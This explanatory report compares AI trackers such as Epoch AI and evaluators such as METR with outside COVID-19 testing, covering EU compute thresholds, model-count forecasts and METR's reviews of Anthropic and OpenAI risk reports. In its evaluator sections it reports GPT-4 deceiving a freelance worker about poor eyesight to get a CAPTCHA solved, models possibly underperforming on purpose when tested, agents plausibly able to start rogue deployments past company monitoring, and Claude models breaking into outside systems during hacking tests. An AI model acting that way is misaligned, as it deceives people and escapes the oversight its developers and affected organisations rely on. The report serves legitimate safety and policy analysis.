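The eight results run from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The Commission had proposed a different value before its public consultation, but changed it after deciding that several of its smaller examples, which academic groups and nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the law was aimed at. A record like this could show that a tracker had influence, but the Commission credits none here and cites a 2020 research paper for the formula.

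Epoch AI does have a connection to the guidelines through the study that Sevilla co-wrote. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the research center ran a pool of 15 outside experts, whose main product was a collection of six studies, including this one. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says that the pool's work informed the guidelines. "Informed" could mean almost anything, so it helps to compare what Erben and colleagues recommended with what the Commission published:

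- **What to count.** They wanted developers to count all computation that directly updates a model's parameters. The guidelines include this and go further, taking in most other computation that improves the model.
- **How to estimate it.** They wanted every developer to report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the parameters and training data. The Commission describes both methods but lets developers choose any method that is accurate to within 30%.
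- **Where to set the systemic-risk threshold.** They recommended raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The guidelines keep 10²⁵, though the Commission would have needed a separate legal act to change it.

The Commission used the experts' work, and the first item looks like partial adoption. But the guidelines describe the two estimation methods as "widely used", so officials could have found them without Epoch AI. The guidelines also credit other experts and the public consultation. No published draft shows a rule that changed because of this study.

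### Forecasts of how many models the law will cover

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) tried to forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Their work relies heavily on Epoch AI. They fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, taken from Epoch's database.

They first projected the total computing power available for AI. Epoch AI's data implied growth of 6.3-fold a year, while a forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, implied 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the second figure three times the weight:

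(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1-fold a year

They then assumed that 30% to 40% of this computing power would go to training models for release, and divided it among large and small models in the same proportions as in past years. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get the ranges below.

| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
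|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the same method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. But they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which makes the test weaker. The database also includes only notable models, so the medians are probably somewhat low. But the AI Act does not apply to models released only in China, so the EU could have fewer models to oversee than forecast.

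Raising the threshold tenfold would delay the growth in the Commission's workload by about two years. In the table's median forecast, 45 models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2025, and 47 exceed 10²⁶ two years later. The figures for 2026 and 2028 are similarly close, at 77 and 81. A threshold that moved with the frontier would keep the workload steadier. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year in the median forecast.

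A moving threshold would also give trackers much more power, since someone would have to determine the size of the largest training run. Erben and colleagues warn that developers might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. The Commission could use the notifications it receives instead of trackers' figures, but these notifications cover only models that developers intend to sell in the EU.

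Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to project the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their projection for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range for a regulator to plan its hiring around. They still cited the prospect of hundreds of models as a reason to raise the threshold, because the Commission would not have enough people to assess them all. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 would mean about two models for each employee in the unit.

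These projections have not yet led to a new threshold. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

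If the Commission does raise the threshold, pressure from France and Germany would explain the change at least as well as a tracker's forecast would. Both countries were already pushing for a higher threshold in July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision.

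### What officials buy and cite

Most of the public evidence on official use comes from Epoch AI's own account of 2025, which it published in January 2026 while trying to raise $3 million. The account lists 107 notable mentions in media and reports, twice as many as the year before. They include a Federal Reserve note on competition in AI and an International Energy Agency report on energy, but these citations alone don't show that Epoch's numbers changed any decisions.

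The paid work is better evidence. Epoch AI names the UK AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office as consulting clients, and says that ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned some of its short data analyses. An agency that pays for advice presumably intends to use it. But Epoch AI's account does not include what the agencies asked, what it told them, or what they did next, so the contracts are evidence that governments use its work, not that the work changed their decisions.

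Staff also briefed members of Congress at a conference, congressional aides in Washington, and officials in the British government's AI directorate. METR gave written testimony to the Senate in September 2026. In both cases the information reached people who make decisions, but there is no evidence that it changed what they decided.

Epoch AI asked its users how its research had helped them and published some of their replies. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a German policy group, said that a report on Germany's AI computing strategy had relied heavily on Epoch AI's database of computing clusters. The report then "informed conversations with senior policymakers in Germany". This is an unusually clear link between a dataset and a government, but it goes no further than conversations. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote that people in Washington trust Epoch AI whichever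 side of the AI debate they are on. If so, officials may rely on its numbers more than public documents show. But Epoch AI chose which replies to publish, and people who had found its work useless probably had little reason to answer.

The COVID Tracking Project left a similar record, but officials in 2020 had no adequate count of their own. Officials who consult Epoch AI can often get some of the same information from developers or hire another analyst. The EU can now demand training compute figures from the companies it regulates.

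Outside data could still help the EU catch a developer that doesn't report. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a database of large computing clusters and looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Epoch AI already collects much of this information. Its estimates could justify an inquiry but would rarely prove a violation, because the two standard ways of estimating training compute can give results that differ by a factor of two.

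### Use inside the companies

Developers use trackers' methods even though they have more data on their own models than any outsider. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in Epoch AI's survey that his company was applying the "Rosetta Stone" method to its internal models. The method puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Shah said that applying it "supports a wide variety of decision-making" and that colleagues were also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he was not yet sure they would use the result.

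This is stronger evidence than a citation in a company's report, because an employee describes unreleased models and connects the method to decisions. He doesn't name them, however. Google DeepMind also commissioned the method and helped to write the paper, so it might well have developed something similar alone, and its use of the method doesn't show that Epoch AI persuaded an outside company.

Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and developers report time horizons for their models. Here, too, companies routinely use outside measures. Showing that these measures changed a decision would require more evidence, such as a developer postponing a release because its newest model scored far above the trend, and saying that it would otherwise have gone ahead.

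OpenAI has also paid Epoch AI for a set of mathematics problems, and xAI commissioned an Epoch AI study of Grok 4's mathematical abilities. These purchases show demand for measurement, but not that either company built or released a model differently because of it.

### Incident databases and forecasts

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Their influence is especially hard to isolate because they are compiled largely from news reports, and an official who responds to a serious incident has probably read the same story. A database would make a difference if it revealed a pattern that no single story showed, such as the same failure in products from five companies. The AI Act also now requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the Commission, which gives it its own source for those models.

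Forecasters are among the trackers' heaviest users. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, told Epoch AI that his team had used Epoch AI's index to estimate the recent pace of software progress for a new forecast. Kumar and Manning drew parts of their forecast from *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's database. When several forecasts are based on one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and an official who consults three of them may get much of the same information from each.

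The reply that comes closest to describing a decision is from Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy at the funder Coefficient Giving. He wrote that its strategy for AI grants depends heavily on when it expects advanced AI to arrive. His team often used numbers from Epoch AI's reports to update that estimate. Coefficient Giving has also funded Epoch AI, so this is a satisfied donor's testimonial, and Muehlhauser doesn't name a grant that the numbers changed. Still, his reply suggests that a tracker can influence which AI safety groups get money, even where its effect on governments is hard to find.

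## What do third-party evaluators do, and how does it compare with outside testing for COVID-19?

Third-party evaluators usually need a developer's cooperation, unlike trackers, which can do much of their work with public information. They need it because they test models that the public cannot use yet or review safety claims that rest on private data. In 2020, some outside laboratories tested patients' samples for the virus when official tests were scarce, while others checked whether the antibody tests that companies were selling worked.

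### Finding the virus in Seattle

In February 2020 the Seattle Flu Study had thousands of respiratory samples in storage. Some were left over from routine clinic tests, and others came from people with respiratory symptoms who had joined the study, according to *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington State*, an early version of a paper on the virus's genome. The researchers began testing these samples for the new virus without official clearance.

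Their first positive result, on February 28, came from a sample that was only four days old. They then went back through the earlier samples, with these results, according to *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States*:

| When patients gave the samples | Samples tested | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 to February 20 | 5,270 | 0 |
| Week beginning February 21 | 1,255 | 8 (0.6%) |
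| Week beginning February 28 | 1,862 | 29 (1.6%) |

The samples came largely from people who were already ill, so these percentages don't estimate how many people in Seattle had the virus. But they show that it was spreading locally in late February and had been rare before then. A separate flu research network with a site in Washington State found almost the same timing. None of its 497 samples from January 19 to February 24 contained the virus, and its first positive sample was from February 25.

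The virus's genome suggested that it had been spreading undetected for weeks. The first confirmed American case was a traveler who returned from Wuhan on January 15 and went to a clinic in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, four days later. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, the published version of the genome paper, reported that the viruses from the Washington outbreak looked like direct descendants of the traveler's. His virus had a set of mutations found in only 6 of 224 genomes from China, so a second arrival of the same strain seemed unlikely. If the traveler did start the outbreak, the virus had spread for about six weeks before anyone noticed.

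The researchers could not rule out that the outbreak began with someone else who had a closely related virus. The virus gained about one mutation every 15 days but passed to a new person every four to eight days, so two to four people in a row could carry identical genomes.

Federal officials told the researchers to stop testing because their laboratory lacked the certification needed to diagnose patients. But the state health department worked with them on the genome study, and by May the CDC was using their results in its account of when the virus began to spread in the United States.

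### Checking the antibody tests

*Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays* (Dimech, Curley and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies put hundreds of COVID-19 tests on the market in 2020, and that regulators allowed many of them under emergency rules without a full evaluation. Researchers report two figures for the accuracy of an antibody test. Sensitivity is the share of previously infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of never-infected people who test negative.

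*Performance characteristics of five immunoassays for SARS-CoV-2* compared four commercial tests and a new one from Oxford on the same blood samples. To measure specificity, it used 976 samples from 2014 to 2016, years before the virus appeared, so any positive result had to be false. To measure sensitivity, it used 536 samples from people with confirmed infections, taken at least 20 days after their symptoms began. Abbott's test had a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 99.9%, while DiaSorin's had 96.2% and 98.9%.

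That one-point difference in specificity matters more than it seems to. Suppose that 50 people in a village of 1,000 have had the virus, and everyone takes a test:

| Test | Correct positives (out of 50) | False positives (out of 950) | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 46 | 1 | 98% |
| DiaSorin | 48 | 10 | 82% |

Some other tests did far worse. Dimech and colleagues, who worked at an Australian reference laboratory and the World Health Organization, evaluated 35 kits and found sensitivities from 60.1% to 100% and specificities from 56% to 100%. With a specificity of 56%, a test would wrongly show that 418 of the 950 uninfected villagers had had the virus. Only five of the kits gave no false positives on 55 samples containing substances that might interfere with a test.

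University and hospital laboratories in several cities did similar work. *Comparative assessment of multiple COVID-19 serological technologies* (Pickering, Betancor and colleagues, 2020), from King's College London, supported further evaluation of rapid tests for use in hospitals and the community. In Boston, a group from Massachusetts General Hospital, Harvard and other institutions also checked rapid tests, but *Evaluation of serological lateral flow assays for severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus-2* (Trombetta, Kandigian and colleagues, 2021) did not appear in a journal until June 2021.

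The Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator, at first let companies sell antibody tests without its authorization. In May 2020 it began requiring them to apply for authorization and submit evidence of accuracy. The comparisons above all appeared in journals later, so they can't explain the decision, though other laboratories had already circulated early results. A federal laboratory was also testing kits, so it's hard to say how much the university researchers contributed to the change.

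Like the antibody laboratories, AI evaluators mostly check developers' claims about their own products. For example, a developer may test its model and claim that it can't do much to help someone build a weapon, and the evaluator then checks that claim. The evaluator's job is harder in one respect, because the antibody researchers had blood samples for which they already knew the right answer, and AI evaluators have no comparable stock of models with known dangers.

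### How an AI evaluation works

An evaluation starts with an agreement on what the evaluator will see, for how long, and on what terms. In the summer of 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks how well its models do AI research. METR could also send the model tasks for 10 business days and read the reasoning the model wrote before answering.

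The evaluator then chooses tasks relevant to a particular danger. METR wanted to know how much Mythos 5.1 could contribute to AI research, since a model good at this could speed up the development of more powerful ones. One task was to carry out an open-ended research project and write a report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A third tested reasoning about abstract concepts. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and used these results to supplement it.

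The next step, called elicitation, is to draw out the model's full ability. A low score may only mean that the evaluator gave the model unclear instructions, too little time or poor tools. The score may also depend on the harness, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent and carry out multi-step tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

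The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A criminal who can easily see whether an attempt worked would care more about the 65% than the 10%. A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Reading its reasoning can help an evaluator catch this, but only if the reasoning shows what the model is really doing.

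The evaluator then has to judge what the results mean. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found that the survey was weak evidence, because it had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

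METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests supported the conclusion and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating a field of research. This finding is useful because it shows that Anthropic could not safely reuse the argument if the next model were more capable, which a simple pass or fail would hide.

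The last step is to clear the text for publication. METR wrote the first draft of the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the result. Developers also often ask evaluators to leave things out. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who works at METR, said the public version omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't check that, but they knew what kind of information was missing.

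Other evaluators specialize in different dangers. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or secretly pursue goals of their own. SecureBio tests whether models give people knowledge that would help them make biological weapons. Redwood Research studies how developers can keep control of a model that might be working against them. In October 2026, a Redwood employee and a METR employee reported on weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents.

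### From one model to four companies

In early 2023 ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, to see whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. The staff concluded that it was not yet effective at this. In one exercise, the model got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have poor eyesight.

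ARC Evals could not train the model further to see whether it would improve at these tasks, and it tested only earlier versions, which were less capable in some relevant ways than the one released to the public. No government institute was testing frontier models at the time, which makes this the evaluation most like the Seattle Flu Study's work. But the Seattle researchers already had their samples, while ARC Evals had to ask OpenAI for the model.

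By late 2025 METR could see some of the private evidence behind a developer's safety claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what it had read with what the public would read. It could not do this when a developer shared only the finished version.

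METR also began to look beyond individual releases. According to METR's *Updates*, the organization had argued in January 2025 that testing models just before release was not enough, because they can be dangerous before the public gets them. A company's own staff may use a model for months before anyone else can, and some models are never released. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a report on the industry.

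The first attempt was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR private information on how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and published the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

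The question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into three kinds:

- **Means.** What harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- **Motive.** Might they attempt such actions?
- **Opportunity.** Could an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards?

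METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make one highly robust, so a company that took strong measures could probably stop it. METR expected stopping one to become harder within months.

"Plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities, and the finding is a judgment based on many kinds of evidence, unlike the sensitivity of an antibody test. Some of that evidence came from a METR employee who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents and found several that were new to the company. This gave METR direct evidence about opportunity at Anthropic. Otherwise, it would have relied on the company's description of its own safeguards.

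The companies had less control over this publication than over some of METR's earlier ones. They could redact their own private information and could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, but they had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication. METR promised to point out redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers can't tell how much else was redacted.

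### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed look inside a company so far came later that year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Over those 11 weeks, the team did roughly half a year of one person's work. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI.

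METR's embedded evaluation involved no new tests of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use those models itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of some of what Anthropic provided, including measures of different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR called the access unprecedented.

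METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what the model has to do and whether it has done it. Most of the team agreed with the estimate, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

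The public part of the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year afterward, for example, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's analyses gave these ratios:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier pace |
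|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa notes that the alternative analyses assume different spreads of task difficulty, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. The interval therefore understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

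The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than its index suggested, which would make the recent improvement smaller. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so that including those models distorts the comparison. Also, if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to its normal pace could look like an acceleration.

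METR's access mattered most for models that Anthropic had not released. METR learned when each one became available to most employees, so it could put them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could think progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. With the internal models included, a lasting acceleration looks more likely. An outside tracker could not have seen this from public scores.

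### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. One way to read this is to call the earlier pace 1 and the current pace 2. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, and without its help the pace would be:

2 − 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

On this reading, Anthropic would still be moving 20% faster than before, for other reasons. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those reasons. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share either. The 80% figure is much less certain than the estimate of the pace.

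In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees also estimated that, on average, the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this estimate little weight, but it could be true even if the company is progressing only about twice as fast. For example, a 100-day project might consist of 50 days of desk work and 50 days of waiting for computers to finish training runs. If the desk work goes 12 times faster, it takes about four days, so the whole project takes about 54 days, which is a little less than twice as fast.

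For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human involvement, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will consider the threshold met when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She reads the public version as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. One reason for caution is that METR compared the current pace with a 19-month average, and Anthropic's fastest sustained pace in the past may have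 been higher than that.

Through its access, METR also found that Anthropic was less sure of its position than it had told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the company could plausibly be above two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

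The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "less than two" was accurate but gave a misleading impression of the safety margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

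### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, important intermediate measurements, and details of its forecasts and of the bottlenecks that could slow progress.

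Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible concern, especially for a company whose chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

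METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the gaps more serious.

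Readers who doubted the antibody researchers' figures for Abbott's test could get the test and some old blood samples and repeat the experiment. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment, and even other METR staff would need the company's permission to try. The evaluators had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, and METR reached no conclusion on it.

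The terms may be getting somewhat better. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like that of employees. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic says that it can't veto their findings and can demand redactions only in categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it still decides what belongs in each category.

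## Have evaluators changed what developers and governments do?

Evaluators give specific advice to individual companies, so it is easier to check whether anyone acted on their work than on a tracker's data. The best-documented case is small. OpenAI changed some of its tests in the summer of 2025 after METR criticized them.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. OpenAI acknowledged in the accompanying document that attackers could retrain such a model to get around its safeguards, and that the company would have no way to revoke access. OpenAI therefore tried the attack itself before the release. Its researchers trained the model on material meant to make it more dangerous, then tested whether it had reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's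 safety framework requires stronger safeguards before a model at that level is released.

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) sent back 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had limited the review to advice that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model at all. METR later counted what OpenAI had done:

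| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Requests for other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** | **5 of 6** |

OpenAI's own count was nine. METR rated one urgent request as only partly met, which may explain the difference.

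Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten human experts on the other three biology tests, so the result on ProtocolQA could determine whether a new model counted as "High". METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable and to train the "attack" version of the model on similar material. OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of the test, because the original had inflated their scores. It also added training examples made by having o3 plant errors in biology procedures.

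METR also wanted to know how often the model refused to answer, before and after the retraining. A model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that can't answer it, but an attacker may be able to train the refusals away. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

OpenAI did not adopt four of the six proposed tests or the proposed safeguard, and told METR why. Most importantly, OpenAI did not give METR its definition of "High". When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgment. METR asked again after OpenAI published its results, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Readers therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the threshold for "High", or whether OpenAI changed that threshold after seeing the scores.

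This case meets the standard for demonstrated influence, at least over the tests. The advice and the response are both dated, and OpenAI's document lists the recommendations it applied. Other reviewers may have made some of the same points, but OpenAI went through METR's list item by item. There is no sign that the advice affected the release. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model fell short of "High" and went ahead with the release.

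### Corrections to Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first covered a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the people using them. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic planned the pilot itself as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose.

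An early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant problems, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original problems were gone, many because Anthropic had revised its report. In one case, Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended that it at least summarize what was missing. Anthropic responded by stating in the final report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective training compute, though it did not include the number.

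METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 would reveal any harmful goals it had, because the model might act on them without writing out any reasoning about them. This objection remained in the published review, but METR still agreed that the overall risk was low.

In 2026 METR began publishing its reviews in two versions, which makes the changes much easier to see. METR (2026) reviewed a February 11 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the revision Anthropic sent on March 3, and listed the differences between its two reviews. It did the same in May for Anthropic's broader report on automated research.

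That report relied on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic contacted the five employees who did not choose the lowest answer at first, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR gave Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. By April 27, METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement, so the updated review drops that objection and a minor one.

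The survey's main weakness, which the correction left in place, was that its lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have had the same result as if they had all put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, surveying more people, and dropping a title that revealed which danger level the survey was meant to rule out. It also recommended watching for earlier signs of acceleration, such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

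Anthropic paid more attention to acceleration in its next report, in August 2026. The contents page of the *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. The timing is consistent with a response to METR's objection that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced researchers. However, Anthropic had already treated dramatic acceleration as a separate danger in its 2025 safety framework, and according to METR's review, it shared some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration. Anthropic was therefore already moving in this direction, and METR may at most have sped up the change.

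Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in August, from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's review of the report's misalignment section came out two months later, so it can't explain the change. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. They made small changes to their wording and method in response to Anthropic's feedback, but didn't change their conclusions.

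The reviews also depend on an invitation. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

The most serious disagreement came in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models of July 15 might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, contrary to the company's public report. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any decision because of the finding in the following weeks, so this is the closest thing to a published finding after which nothing changed. METR still rated the risk as low, so it was not asking Anthropic to withdraw the models. But an early-warning threshold is supposed to give people time to prepare, and METR's finding came 16 weeks after July 15, when Anthropic had newer models.

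### An incident found while preparing for a review

Evaluators can also change what a company does before they write anything. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

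Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. In August its staff began gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticed that the search had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The wider search found no other case as serious.

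This is unusually good evidence, because Anthropic itself explained how it found the mistake and had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. The company was doing its own detailed analysis and might have found the gap later anyway, in which case METR's planned review led to an earlier discovery. Any outsider who asked for a complete set of records might have had the same effect, since it did not depend on METR's skill as an investigator.

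Anthropic's other responses came too early to credit to METR. By August 31, Anthropic had already changed some of its security and training practices, while its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described METR's independent review as a plan.

### Where safety frameworks came from

Safety frameworks are probably the most widespread practice that evaluators helped to start. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal for "responsible scaling policies", an early name for these frameworks, on September 26, 2023. Anthropic had published the first one a week earlier.

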